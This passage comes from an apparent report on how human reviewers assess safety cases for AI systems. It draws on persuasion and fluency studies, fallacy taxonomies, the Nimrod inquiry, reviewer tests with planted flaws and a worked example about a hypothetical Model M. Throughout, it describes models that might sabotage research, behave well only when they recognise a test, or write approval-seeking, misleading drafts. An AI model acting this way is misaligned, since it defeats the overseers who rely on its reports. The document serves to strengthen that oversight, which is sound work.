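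The same study found almost no relation between how long people took and how accurate they were (a correlation of about 0.10). Among those who saw only a model's explanation, people who took longer were less accurate (a correlation of −0.54). The paper calls this second correlation weak, but −0.54 is not weak. It may arise because harder claims take longer and produce more errors. A log showing that a reviewer spent forty hours on a safety case is therefore poor evidence that the reviewer checked it well.

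Models can now persuade people in conversation better than professional persuaders can. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first, a model or a human tried to persuade someone of a position on British policy by text chat, and the team measured the person's agreement before and after on a scale from 0 to 100. The models moved people 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public did, and 4.6 points further than elite debaters did. The debaters, four of them world champions, had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

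Much of this advantage came from how much the models could write. They averaged 294 words per reply with almost no delay, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues then limited a model to roughly the debaters' length and speed, and its lead over debaters who had since been coached fell from 4.1 points to zero. Because the limit changed length and speed together, the result doesn't show which mattered more. More facts alone don't explain the advantage, since the debaters made 54% more checkable claims per conversation after coaching without becoming significantly more persuasive.

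These experiments measure how far people's views shift, and a good argument should shift them. A policy question has no agreed answer to score people against, so a shift of 13 points could reflect better judgement, worse judgement or neither. The setup is most relevant to a safety review when the reviewer can question the model that wrote the draft, rather than only read the draft. The model may then answer each objection at once with 300 words, and a reviewer with twenty objections could lose patience well before the model stops producing replies.

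### From lay readers to engineers

Most of the people in these experiments were students or online workers who read a few sentences about an unfamiliar subject. An engineer reviewing a safety case has training, source files and colleagues to ask, and any of these might outweigh an effect of 0.1 to 0.5 standard deviations. Neuroscientists gave explanations little or no extra credit for irrelevant neuroscience, and people with technical degrees gave none for a meaningless equation. The persuasion experiments point the same way but less strongly, since the models' lead over human persuaders shrank only from 7.0 to 5.4 points as people's prior knowledge of the issue rose.

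This protection is narrow, however, because a safety case covers many subjects and every reviewer is a lay reader for some of them. A reviewer who knows how Model M's probe works may not know whether 400 simulated tasks are enough, and a statistician may take the probe on trust. If each part goes to someone who knows its subject, nobody may be checking the steps that connect the parts. Those steps are often written in ordinary language, where readers are least likely to notice their own lack of expertise.

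The evidence is thinnest on whether smooth writing makes reviewers check less. None of these experiments compared how many files experts open after reading a smooth draft and after reading a clumsy one. In the study by Wen and colleagues, evaluators accepted more wrong outputs even though they put in no less effort. A reviewer with 200 pages and two days will probably spend less time on the parts that read well, but this is a guess. It would be easy to test by recording which files reviewers open.

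### What cheap remedies can do

Even if easy reading makes people careless, a hard-to-read font did not make them reason better in the 17 experiments pooled by Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015) in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*. Across more than 7,000 people, the average score on three trick questions was 1.42 with the hard font and 1.43 with a normal one, though people took slightly longer over the hard font, about 53 seconds rather than 50. The pool included a well-known experiment in which 40 Princeton students averaged 2.45 with the hard font and 1.90 with the normal one. The other 16 experiments were attempts to repeat it.

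Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich (2020), in *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems*, also found no benefit from hard-to-read fonts, whatever the reader's skill with numbers. Trippas, Handley and Verde (2014), in *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning*, tested short deductive arguments, which are closer to a safety argument, and found that hard-to-read text made people less accurate. These findings are a reason not to make a safety case hard to read in the hope that reviewers will think harder.

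Rewriting drafts in plain language has better support, but mainly if it covers every draft. Oppenheimer's results suggest that plain wording raises ratings for good and bad texts alike, which does no lasting harm if the threshold rises too. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins found that people chose worst when only the weaker text had decoration, and removing decoration from every draft prevents that. No experiment here tested whether plain rewriting helps people find a flaw in a long argument. The rewriter may also change the content. Changing "no significant signs of deceptive intent" to "no signs of deceptive intent" makes the claim stronger than the evidence, and someone has to compare the two versions to notice.

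Limits on length and speed removed the models' lead over coached debaters, but the restricted model was still as persuasive as the debaters, who moved people by nearly 10 points. A word limit also doesn't prevent arguments that are short and wrong, like the two clear pages about the wrong lift brake. Its main benefit may be that a shorter argument leaves more time to check the evidence, so the limit should apply to the argument and not to the test records behind it. In a live exchange with a model, reviewers could limit the length of replies or answer the objections afterwards.

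Hiding the author's name can remove a larger bias than writing style produces. In another of Oppenheimer's experiments, 39 students read a paragraph by Descartes in a simpler or a more complex translation, and only half of them knew who had written it. His name raised the rating of the author's intelligence by 1.6 to 1.8 points out of 7, about twice the effect of the simpler translation. This effect is partly reasonable, since knowing that the author is Descartes tells readers something about his intelligence. Reviewers could similarly trust a company's argument more than it deserves because of the company's good name. But technical details would often identify the company even if its name were hidden, and reviewers should still know whether a model wrote the draft, since that affects which errors to look for.

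Warnings are easy to give, but it is unclear whether they help readers tell sound arguments from unsound ones. Readers discount fluency when they can see an irrelevant cause for it, but they may overcorrect. When Oppenheimer printed an essay on a printer that was low on toner, students rated its author *more* intelligent than when the print was clear (5.0 versus 4.0). That experiment had only 27 participants and no explicit warning, so it is weak evidence about overcorrection or warnings. In *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition* (Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello, 2016), people learned to treat easy reading as a sign of falsehood, although this was harder when the ease came from repetition. A reviewer who has learned to distrust smooth drafts will reject more of them, including sound ones. Unless the warning also gets the reviewer to open the evidence, it mostly makes the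 reviewer stricter without improving their ability to tell which drafts are sound.

Of these remedies, matching the wording to the strength of the evidence has the best support, because it improved both discrimination and average belief in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues. The draft safety argument claims that Model M "will not sabotage the research it is given". A better match for the first piece of evidence would be "Model M sabotaged none of 400 simulated tasks, and we don't know how closely these resemble real research."

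The remedy is harder to apply to a safety argument than to a trivia quiz. Steyvers and colleagues could read a model's confidence from its probabilities and check it against known answers, but there is no known answer to whether Model M will commit sabotage. Asking the drafting model to add hedges could also backfire if training has rewarded it for winning approval, since it may learn which hedges reassure reviewers. Someone has to decide from the evidence how strong each claim should be before the wording can help the next reader.

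## What expert reviewers catch, and how to measure it

Expert reviewers are usually the ones who judge whether a safety case's claims are stronger than its evidence. Very little research has measured how well they do this. The closest attempt is *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, published in 2006 by Greenwell, Knight and colleagues. Two members of their own team separately read three published safety cases, marked any reasoning that seemed faulty and noted why. The two readers then compared notes and agreed on which marks pointed to real fallacies. They judged only the form of the arguments, not whether the systems were safe.

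| Safety case | Part reviewed | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Distinct fallacies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less vertical distance between aircraft over Europe | 9 pages of GSN diagrams | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Radioactive waste store in Swiss clay | 22 pages of text | 3 (1 withdrawn) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| One safety case for all European airspace | 2 pages of GSN diagrams | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

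A typical fallacy in the first case concerns the training of flight crews. The conclusion is that there is enough direct evidence that the design of the training is valid, and it rests on four premises. Three of them are only statements that someone has specified various parts of the training, which doesn't show that the design is valid.

The raw overlap in this case, 4 fallacies out of 29, is misleading because one faulty inference occurs 15 times. Reviewer B flagged it every time, while reviewer A flagged it four times and then ignored it. If A had kept flagging it, the two would have agreed on 15 of the 29 items and looked fairly consistent, but they would still have agreed on only one flaw. Counting the repeated inference once leaves 15 different flaws, of which A found 12 and B found 4, with only the repeated inference found by both.

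Counted this way, the pair found 31 flaws across the three cases. A found 24 and B found 12, so B missed about 60% of the known flaws. The true miss rates are probably higher, since nobody knows how many flaws both missed. Greenwell and colleagues suggest that A found a greater variety because A had more experience with logic, which is plausible but based on only two people. The team also picked cases that people could follow without expert knowledge of the field. Air traffic engineers might have found other flaws, or dismissed some of these.

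Both reviewers did catch what looks like the most serious flaw in the third case. The case gives two arguments that the whole airspace is safe, one region by region and one from the air traffic rules, but neither version covers handovers between controllers in neighbouring regions. This somewhat eases the worry that reviewers check the parts of an argument and neglect the connections, although here the whole argument fitted on two pages.

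### A list of fallacies that leaves out style

Greenwell and colleagues then collected the fallacies defined in five general works on reasoning and kept 33 that are likely to appear in safety arguments. They sorted these into eight categories so a reviewer can start from the kind of argument they are reviewing without knowing the whole list. The examples below apply the categories to the lift.

| Category | Fallacies | Example |
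|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 2 | The lift is safe because it has no unsafe parts. |
| Diversionary arguments | 2 | Forty pages on the doors surround one weak page on the brake. |
| Fallacious appeals | 6 | Most other lift companies use this brake. |
| Mathematical fallacies | 5 | Three test drops support a claim about one failure in a million. |
| Unsupported assertions | 3 | Nobody knows of another way for the brake to fail, and nobody has looked. |
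| Anecdotal arguments | 5 | The brake held in one well-known accident, so it will hold in others. |
| Omission of key evidence | 5 | Each part passed its own test, but nobody tested the parts together. |
| Linguistic fallacies | 5 | The text calls two types of brake "the brake". |

The list helps with the draft for Model M, which reports that outside testers examined the model for two weeks and found nothing. Treating a lack of evidence against a claim as support for it is the fallacy of arguing from ignorance, but Greenwell and colleagues make an exception for arguments based on a sufficiently exhaustive search. A reviewer therefore has to find out what the testers looked for and whether two weeks was long enough to find it.

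To shorten the list, the team assumed that safety arguments contain no emotional appeals or deliberate deception, and dropped the fallacies that involve either, including "style over substance".

The assumption about deception is doubtful for drafts written by models. Mythos 5.1 sometimes asserted claims it knew were false when a developer told it to, and training a model to win approval can make its drafts misleading without any intent to deceive.

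Leaving style off the list is also hard to defend when language models write the drafts, but putting it back wouldn't help much. A reviewer can point to a circular argument on the page, but a sound draft and an unsound one may have exactly the same style. The closest thing to a style problem that a reviewer can flag is "verbose argument", which is already on the list.

### Safety cases that passed review

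The assumption of honesty didn't always hold for human authors either. On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, finished only a year earlier. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, a team at the Ministry of Defence carried out the third, and QinetiQ was the independent adviser.

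The official inquiry, whose executive summary is reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, found that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and the fatal hazard had both labels. The company deliberately did not disclose at the handover meetings how much work was unfinished. The ministry's team failed to read the reports carefully and later rated the fatal hazard "Tolerable". QinetiQ signed off the work without having read any of the reports. Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the inquiry, recalls in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session.

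Nimrod is poor evidence about what experts miss when they read a safety case, because the people responsible mostly didn't read it. It does show that an approval signature, even from an independent adviser, can mean very little. Haddon-Cave found that audits of military safety cases tended to look at process rather than substance. An earlier inquiry into British rail safety had heard the same complaint from a former railway inspector, who said that the question of whether the safety case itself was adequate "is seldom asked".

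The inquiry also blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. People who begin with that belief tend to look for evidence that supports it, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Haddon-Cave warns that GSN can encourage this, since the diagram starts from the goal of showing that the system is safe.

Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, tested experimentally whether the notation affects the structure of the arguments people build. Hobbs (2019), in *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*, cautiously cites the experiment as "some evidence" that GSN leads to confirmation bias.

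His account of his company's safety cases is more informative. BlackBerry QNX makes an operating system for cars and other safety-critical products. Between 2010 and 2016 it prepared six safety cases, each in GSN and again as a network of probabilities, and all six satisfied outside auditors. For the 2018 case, the engineers had to record every reason to doubt the system's safety and then try to eliminate it. They found more than twenty problems that the earlier cases had missed. Some were trivial, but others took so long to fix that the company had to file thirteen requests with its certification body, each with a repair plan.

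One of these problems concerned an automatic check that programmers have to run on every code change. When asked whether they followed this rule, programmers had always said yes, and a spot check supported their answer. When asked whether they could think of any occasion when someone hadn't followed it, some said that people didn't always publish fresh results when a change came back for another review. They had been worried about this for some time but had no good way to report it. In *Paint the Iceberg Yellow*, a podcast interview (Hobbs and White), Hobbs illustrates the difference between the two questions with a game. He shows people the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 and lets them test guesses about what comes next. Most try 12, 14 and 16, hear that these fit, and conclude that the rule is even numbers. The rule is only that each number is larger than the last, which they discover when somebody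 tries 137.

The QNX result is a before-and-after comparison by an advocate of the new method, with no control group. A fresh look after two years might have found some of the problems whatever question was asked. Not everyone accepts that confirmation bias is a serious problem for trained reviewers. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, someone who has taught logic for decades reports not having seen the bias systematically impair students once they have learned the material. That is an impression, not a measurement, but so is much of the evidence on the other side. The QNX result does establish that six safety cases in a row can pass professional audits with findable problems still in them. Hobbs notes that the auditors could have found every example he describes.

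### Supervising a draft instead of writing one

All of these cases had human authors. *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, 2025), written for NASA, surveyed 14 works on using language models to write assurance arguments, find doubts about them or translate them into formal logic. Eight reported some test of how well this worked. Several quizzed the model on the notation, although the answers are in online manuals. Others checked whether the model could reproduce arguments or doubts that people had already written. These were small academic examples published before the models' training cut-off dates, so the models may have seen them. Graydon and Lehman conclude that the studies had not shown the models to be effective.

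The survey covers models that are now old, so its doubts about what models can write may be out of date. Its point about supervision applies to any model. People still have to supervise a model that writes the draft, which is a different task from writing, and Graydon and Lehman say that nobody knows how well people do it. An engineer who writes a safety argument has to find a reason for every step and will probably notice when there isn't one, whereas a supervisor only has to decide whether the reason already on the page is good enough.

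Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, asks why he preferred the "worse" safety report. He distinguishes people who produce a good case *because* they struggled, since the effort forced them to understand the system, from people who produce one *despite* struggling, for instance with unwieldy documents. A tool that removes the second kind of struggle saves time, but one that removes the first may leave a developer with a good report and a poor understanding of its own system. This suggests an answer to his question that he doesn't spell out, which is that a reviewer can see places in a rough report where the author's understanding is thin, and polish would hide them.

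Bloomfield also tried using models to find doubts about a safety case. He found the exchange useful but "somewhat addictive", and says it can reduce scrutiny and displace actual thinking, among other drawbacks.

There seems to be no published study that counts the flaws experts miss when they review complete safety arguments written by models. *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) reports the nearest, a user study in which eight practitioners used a model to suggest defeaters (specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a reasoning step) while developing assurance cases. They found the suggestions clear and easy to review, and added about 32% of them to their cases. This is weak evidence about how reviewers handle whole drafts, because accepting a bad defeater only wastes some time on a false doubt, while accepting a bad argument creates false confidence.

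### Testing reviewers with planted flaws

A developer or regulator can test its own reviewers without waiting for that study. Nobody knew how many flaws the three cases behind Greenwell and colleagues' figures contained. The overlap between reviewers gives a rough estimate, which the search for defeaters can use, but a tester who adds flaws deliberately can count how many of them the reviewers miss.

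A test could run as follows:

1. Collect short safety arguments that specialists have checked much more thoroughly than a normal review would.
2. Put one flaw into each of half the arguments. The eight categories above help to vary the kind of flaw.
3. Have the same model rewrite all the arguments in the same style and at similar length, then check that it hasn't repaired a flaw or introduced a new one.
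4. Give reviewers the mixture with the underlying evidence, without telling them how many arguments have flaws.
5. Ask them to accept or reject each argument and to say exactly what is wrong with the ones they reject.

The third step matters because people who insert flaws by hand tend to leave traces, such as a clumsy sentence in the middle of a smooth paragraph. Reviewers could then score well by noticing the editing. The evidence also has to match the flaw. If the flaw is that engineers tested an older type of brake, the test records should show the older type, as they would in real life.

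The last step separates finding the flaw from rejecting the argument by luck. A reviewer who rejects the lift argument because it has too few diagrams hasn't found the flaw, which is the wrong brake. Sometimes a reviewer objects to something the tester didn't plant, and the specialists then have to decide whether it is a false alarm or a real flaw they overlooked. Greenwell and colleagues' own reviewers flagged one passage in the waste-store case and later agreed it was sound.

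Sound arguments are necessary because a team can avoid every miss by rejecting everything. Suppose two teams each review 60 flawed and 60 sound arguments. Team 1 accepts 6 of the flawed ones and rejects 12 of the sound ones. Team 2 accepts only 3 flawed ones but rejects 30 sound ones. Team 2 has half as many misses, but it is worse at telling the two kinds apart:

Team 1: *d*′ = z(0.80) − z(0.10) ≈ 2.12

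Team 2: *d*′ = z(0.50) − z(0.05) ≈ 1.64

Team 2 is simply stricter. With a stricter standard, Team 1 could cut its misses to 5% and still accept about 68% of the sound arguments, compared with Team 2's 50%.

The same test can compare ways of reviewing. Greenwell and colleagues planned similar trials, in which students and professional engineers would mark which safety arguments were fallacious, some using the list and some without it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends giving internal and outside challengers the explicit goal of finding flaws, and a tester could check how much that instruction helps by giving it to only half the reviewers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the miss rate from 30% to 15%, the tester needs about 120 reviews of flawed arguments in each group. Running the same test on automated reviewers costs far less.

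### How many planted flaws are enough

A perfect score on a short test proves less than it seems to. The calculation is the one for the lift brake that held in 300 drops. Reviewers who miss a fraction *m* of flaws will find all *n* planted ones with probability (1 − *m*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect score, at 95% confidence:

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

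For larger tests the answer is close to 3/*n*. The last column gives the corresponding limit when the reviewers miss one flaw.

| Planted flaws | Highest plausible miss rate after no misses | After one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 20 | 14% | 22% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 15% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

A team that finds all 10 planted flaws might therefore still miss a quarter of such flaws in the long run. In the resubmission example, 30% of drafts were unsound and reviewers passed 90% of the sound ones. If those reviewers had a miss rate of 26%, about 11% of the drafts they accepted on a first try would be unsound, hardly better than the original 12.5%. A miss rate of 4.9% would lower that to 2.3%.

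Reading sixty flawed arguments and sixty sound ones takes 60 hours at half an hour each. That pace is feasible for two-page arguments but not for complete safety cases. Four reviewers could split the work and spend 15 hours each, but the result would be an average that could hide one very poor reviewer. Short arguments also can't test whether reviewers notice contradictions between distant chapters. A sensible compromise might be to run the large test on short arguments and add a few long ones, although so few could reveal a serious problem but not rule one out.

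The calculation also assumes that the flaws are independent. Sixty variations on the wrong-brake mistake are closer to one flaw than to sixty, much like the inference that reviewer B flagged 15 times. A team that knows to look for that mistake will find all sixty, and the formula will then give 4.9% even though nobody has tested how often the team misses other kinds of flaws.

### When a good score doesn't carry over

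Even a large and varied test measures reviewers' performance only on flaws like the ones planted in it. This is a serious limitation when the model has been optimised for approval. In the earlier example, reviewers caught 80 of the 100 errors in a set of drafts before training, but only 5 of the 25 that remained afterwards. A test that drew its flaws from the original 100 errors would give a miss rate of 20%, but the same reviewers miss 80% of the errors in the trained model's drafts.

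Testers can reduce this problem by choosing harder flaws. The best source is probably drafts that passed an earlier review and later turned out to be wrong, since they contain errors that reviewers missed. Rejected versions of the same draft are less useful, because someone caught what was wrong with them. A tester could also tell a model to insert flaws that the review team is likely to overlook, keep the ones that a first group of reviewers misses, and use them to test a second group. This would overestimate the miss rate for ordinary drafts, but it would show which kinds of flaw the team is worst at finding.

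Reviewers may also read more carefully when they know they are being tested. Mixing planted flaws into their ordinary work gives a more realistic result. It requires the reviewers' agreement in advance, and someone has to remove the planted arguments before anyone acts on them. The QinetiQ staff who signed off the Nimrod reports unread might well have done better in an announced test, but a few flaws planted in those reports would have revealed that they weren't reading them.

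## Restating the argument so that gaps show

A reviewer who rewrites a safety argument before judging it can find gaps that are easy to read past. In fluent prose, one sentence can follow another with no reason connecting them. A list of premises and conclusions leaves an obvious hole where the reason should be. The work goes in this order:

1. Extract the top claim.
2. Write each step as premises followed by a conclusion.
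3. Define the vague terms.
4. Ask of each step whether all its premises could be true and its conclusion false.
5. If so, add the missing premise as an explicit claim.
6. Trace every citation to its source and check that the source supports the sentence that cites it.

Nobody seems to have measured how many more flaws reviewers catch by restating an argument, although a test with planted flaws could measure this. So far, the support for restatement comes from worked examples.

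### Restating the draft for Model M

The draft for Model M has two top claims. It opens with the claim that the model "will not sabotage the research it is given" and ends with the claim that it is "safe to use for internal research". Safe use covers more than the absence of sabotage, since a model with no hidden aims could still leak confidential data or delete a colleague's results by mistake. The review board should assess the draft only as an argument about sabotage and ask for a separate argument about the other risks of internal use.

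Written as a premise and a conclusion, the argument from E1 is short:

> Premise: Model M completed 400 simulated tasks with no instances of sabotage.
>
> Conclusion: Model M will not sabotage research in internal use.

The reviewer now looks for ways in which the premise could be true and the conclusion false. Model M might recognise simulated tasks and behave well only in those. It might have altered a result so subtly that the graders didn't notice. Or it might sabotage 1 task in 500. In that case it would still have a 45% chance (0.998^400) of completing 400 tasks without sabotaging any, and would go on to sabotage about 20 of the next 10,000.

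The most important missing premise is "M behaves in real use as it does in simulated tasks". Without it, E1 is evidence only about simulations. The argument also needs a premise about the graders. But no premise of this kind justifies "will not", so the claim itself must be weaker. By the calculation used for the lift brake, 400 clean tasks are compatible with a sabotage rate of up to 0.75%, at 95% confidence.

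| Restated argument from E1 | In the draft? | Possible support |
|---|---|---|
| M sabotaged none of 400 simulated tasks, as far as the graders could tell. | Yes, without the qualification | The transcripts |
| The graders would have recognised sabotage. | No | A test in which the graders look for sabotage that someone has planted |
| M is no more likely to sabotage a real task than a simulated one. | No | Nothing in E1, E2 or E3 as described |
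| Therefore M sabotages fewer than 1 real task in 130 (95% confidence, independent tasks). | No, the draft has "will not" | The three lines above |

The third line is a narrower version of the missing premise. Model M will surely behave differently in some respects in real use, but the argument only requires that it not commit more sabotage there.

Choosing the premise takes some judgement, because a reviewer can close any gap with "if the premises are true, so is the conclusion". That premise makes the step valid but gives reviewers nothing to check. Logicians call an argument with an unstated premise an enthymeme. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) describes testing whether the conclusion now follows as "only a mechanical completeness check". The recognised pattern of argument sets the real limit on what a reader may add. E1 is an argument from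 a sample, and the usual unstated premise in that pattern is that the sample represents the whole.

The vaguest term is "significant", in E2's claim that the probe found "no significant signs" of deceptive intent. It could mean statistically significant, above an alarm threshold the developer chose, or important in someone's opinion. A usable version would be "the probe's score stayed below *T* on all 400 tasks, and at that threshold it detects 90% of known deceptive cases". The draft gives neither figure, so the board can't tell what result would have counted as a sign. E2 also needs a premise connecting deceptive intent, as the probe measures it, with sabotage.

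The reviewer checks citations last, when it is clear what each one has to support. Because "no significant signs" is a quotation, the reviewer should find it in the probe report and read the full sentence. If that sentence is "no significant signs in the 40 transcripts we examined", the quotation is accurate but misleading, because it omits the fact that the other 360 were not examined. The reviewer should also check that the source exists and concerns the same version of the model. In *CLEAR* (2025), a study of models rewriting arguments, the older model Llama 3.1 invented further references when the original text contained some. Graydon and Lehman list the quality of evidence citations among 14 questions researchers still need to answer about using models in safety work.

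### How Assurance 2.0 makes authors fill the gaps

A reviewer has to do all this afterwards if the author didn't do it at the start. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes a method that makes the author do most of it. The author may use only five kinds of step, called building blocks, which *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases* (Bloomfield and Netkachova, 2014) derived from the structure of real cases. Each block generally comes with a side-claim (or side-condition), an extra premise that must hold for the step to work. The examples here are for the lift.

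| Block | Use | Example | Side-claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | Splits a claim into parts | The brake engages, holds a full car and stays in its tested condition. | The brake has no other way to fail. |
| Substitution | Supports one claim with a claim about something else | The brake on the rig holds, so the brake in the building will. | Both are the same type and carry the same load. |
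| Concretion | Makes a general claim precise | "The brake is safe" becomes "the brake stops a full car within two metres". | Stopping within two metres prevents injury. |
| Calculation or proof | Derives a result from other results | 300 drops without a failure put the failure rate below 1%, at 95% confidence. | The drops are independent. |
| Evidence incorporation | Connects a claim to evidence | The log records 300 drops and no failures. | The log is complete. |

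Logically, a side-claim is one more premise. The step has the form

(side-claim ∧ subclaims) → parent claim

and the side-claim gets its own place in the diagram only so that people look at it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* gives an AI example. A developer claims that it can detect a new type of cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. Three subclaims cover monitoring incidents, revising the safety case and carrying out the emergency shutdown. Even if all three are true, the total could exceed seven days, because nothing rules out a delay between one activity and the next. The side-claim that there is no such delay makes the step valid, and it also shows a reviewer where to push. The same case relies on a successful test of the shutdown procedure, with a side-claim that the test represents real conditions. That is nearly the premise missing from Model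 M's draft.

Bloomfield and Rushby want every reasoning step to be deductive where possible, so that true premises guarantee the conclusion. They argue that "doubts have nowhere to hide" then. An author who can't yet close a gap may insert a side-claim that reads "something missing here". No evidence supports this claim, so it stays visible as unfinished work. A language model writing a draft could use the same placeholder instead of hiding the gap, if its instructions allowed that.

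*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) says that an argument from evidence needs two steps. The lower step supports a claim about "something measured", and the upper one turns it into a claim about "something useful". One example is American bombers in the Second World War. Damaged aircraft came back with 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines, which seemed to favour armouring the fuselage. But the measurement covered only aircraft that had survived. The statistician Abraham Wald concluded that aircraft with heavy engine damage had not returned, so the engines needed the armour. The measured claim was about damage and the useful one was about survival, and nobody had justified the move between them. The draft for Model M likewise moves from a claim about simulated tasks to one about real research without justifying the step.

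A measured claim can also be too loose. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that almost any system will eventually pass *N* tests if failures along the way don't count. They replace "passed *N* tests" with "*N* successive failure-free demands and no other failures". For Model M, the board should ask whether the developer ran exactly 400 tasks or ran 450 and left out 50 as invalid.

Adding a side-claim moves a doubt without reducing it. In *Formal Assurance Arguments*, Graydon gives the example of a premise that engineers identified hazards adequately. Changing it to "all hazards have been identified" makes the argument deductive but, he writes, "would merely relocate the unavoidable induction". Bloomfield and Rushby don't claim otherwise, since they describe their premises as reasonable or plausible, not certain. The restatement doesn't make the board more confident in Model M, but the board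 is better placed to refuse because it can now name the premise that nobody has supported.

Supporting that premise may be very hard. Engineers can understand a conventional system's design well enough to argue that it will work the same way in service as in testing. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, consider such understanding infeasible for systems built with machine learning, whose inner workings are opaque. They prefer to put simpler, well-understood safeguards around the model. Model M's developer could do something similar by having people check its results before anyone relies on them. The safety argument would then depend mainly on those checks, and the developer would need to restate it from the beginning.

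### What a proof checker can establish

Once the steps are explicit, someone can translate them into symbols and check the logic with software. In a proof assistant such as Lean, which is a program for writing mathematical proofs, a component called the kernel accepts or rejects each proof. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains that faulty automation elsewhere in the software does no harm, because the kernel will reject an invalid proof. People can therefore be very confident that a conclusion follows from its formal premises.

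For Model M, let *S* stand for the clean simulated tasks, *G* for the graders' ability to recognise sabotage, *R* for the premise about real use, and *N* for the limited conclusion. Given the rule (*S* ∧ *G* ∧ *R*) → *N* and the premises *S*, *G* and *R*, a checker will accept *N*. If someone deletes *R*, the proof fails and the gap is obvious. But the checker will also accept *N* if the author writes the rule as *S* → *N*. Graydon's example of such a rule is that code will meet its deadlines if somebody has reviewed it and it has passed its unit tests. A language model whose argument must pass a checker can assert whatever rule it needs.

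The checker also has no access to what the symbols mean. Graydon shows this with a fictional company, the Desert Bank. From the premises that banks are next to rivers and that the Desert Bank is a bank, the software derives that the Desert Bank is next to a river. "Sabotage" could cause the same problem in Model M's case. If the graders counted only deleted or corrupted files, while the top claim also covers slightly biased results, using one symbol for both meanings would produce a valid proof of something that E1 doesn't support.

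Even in mathematics, where terms are precise, translation can change a statement's meaning. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set has a maximum, meaning that there is a point where its value is at least as high as at every other point. Swapping two phrases gives "for every point, there is a point where the value is at least as high", which is trivially true because every point is as high as itself. Both are well-formed statements in Lean. In a pilot study, 19% of a leading system's translations of graduate-level mathematics changed the meaning in some way.

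### A test with 285 real claims

Safety claims are much less tidy than theorems. Bloomfield had Google's Gemini Pro translate 285 claims from real safety cases into subject-verb-object triples, then turn each triple back into English. People and software then compared each reconstruction with the original.

| Result | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Direct match | 101 | 35% |
| Small differences, same meaning | 148 | 52% |
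| Meaning changed or lost | 36 | 13% |

A safety case contains many claims, so even an 87% success rate per claim makes an error somewhere in the argument likely. If errors were independent, all the claims in a 20-claim argument would keep their meaning only about 7% of the time.

Qualifications were often lost. "Internal and external non-nominal conditions" became "postulated non-nominal conditions", which no longer makes clear that both kinds are covered. Another claim lost the clause "necessary to support safe operations". Some of this is due to the format, since a triple has little room for conditions. A newer model with a richer notation would probably do better, and Bloomfield recommends trying one. He also found the failures useful, because a claim that is hard to formalise often needs attention.

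### Why translating back can hide an error

The 13% may be too low, because translating back can miss a mistake in the first translation. Bloomfield's example is the phrase "Threat assessment by system architecture", which has no verb. Suppose it means that someone performed the assessment, but the model translates it as a claim that the assessment "is adequate". The back-translation will also contain "is adequate", so it will match the faulty triple, and a person comparing it with the original phrase will see nothing that contradicts it.

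Translating back into English can also hide an error. A model may drop a qualification when it writes the formal version, then restore it in the English because safety claims usually contain one. The two English versions then match even though the formal version is wrong. Mistakes in translating back would make a good formal version look bad, so the true error rate could be higher or lower than 13%.

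*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) adds another stage. A model translates the text into logic, back into English and into logic again, and software compares the two formal versions. The comparison no longer relies on a person's impression of similarity, but if the model misreads a phrase the same way twice, the two versions will still match. The paper therefore treats agreement as "necessary but not sufficient". *claimcheck* (2026) reports a comparison on hand-labelled mathematical statements in which the round trip scored 0.65 and its competitor 0.85 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed errors and false alarms. Translating back is worth doing because it takes little effort and finds large losses of meaning, but someone still has to compare the formal claim with the original.

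### Whether formalising is worth the cost

Graydon doubts that safety engineers need formal logic for their arguments. He surveyed 20 papers that proposed some form of it and found no substantial evidence of benefit in any of them. He also examined the 45 fallacies that Greenwell and colleagues had found in three real safety cases. They fall into seven kinds, such as ambiguous language, omitted evidence and reasons that don't fit the claim. None is strictly a matter of logical form, so a proof checker alone would not have identified them. Formal notation also excludes readers who never learned it, who may include managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors.

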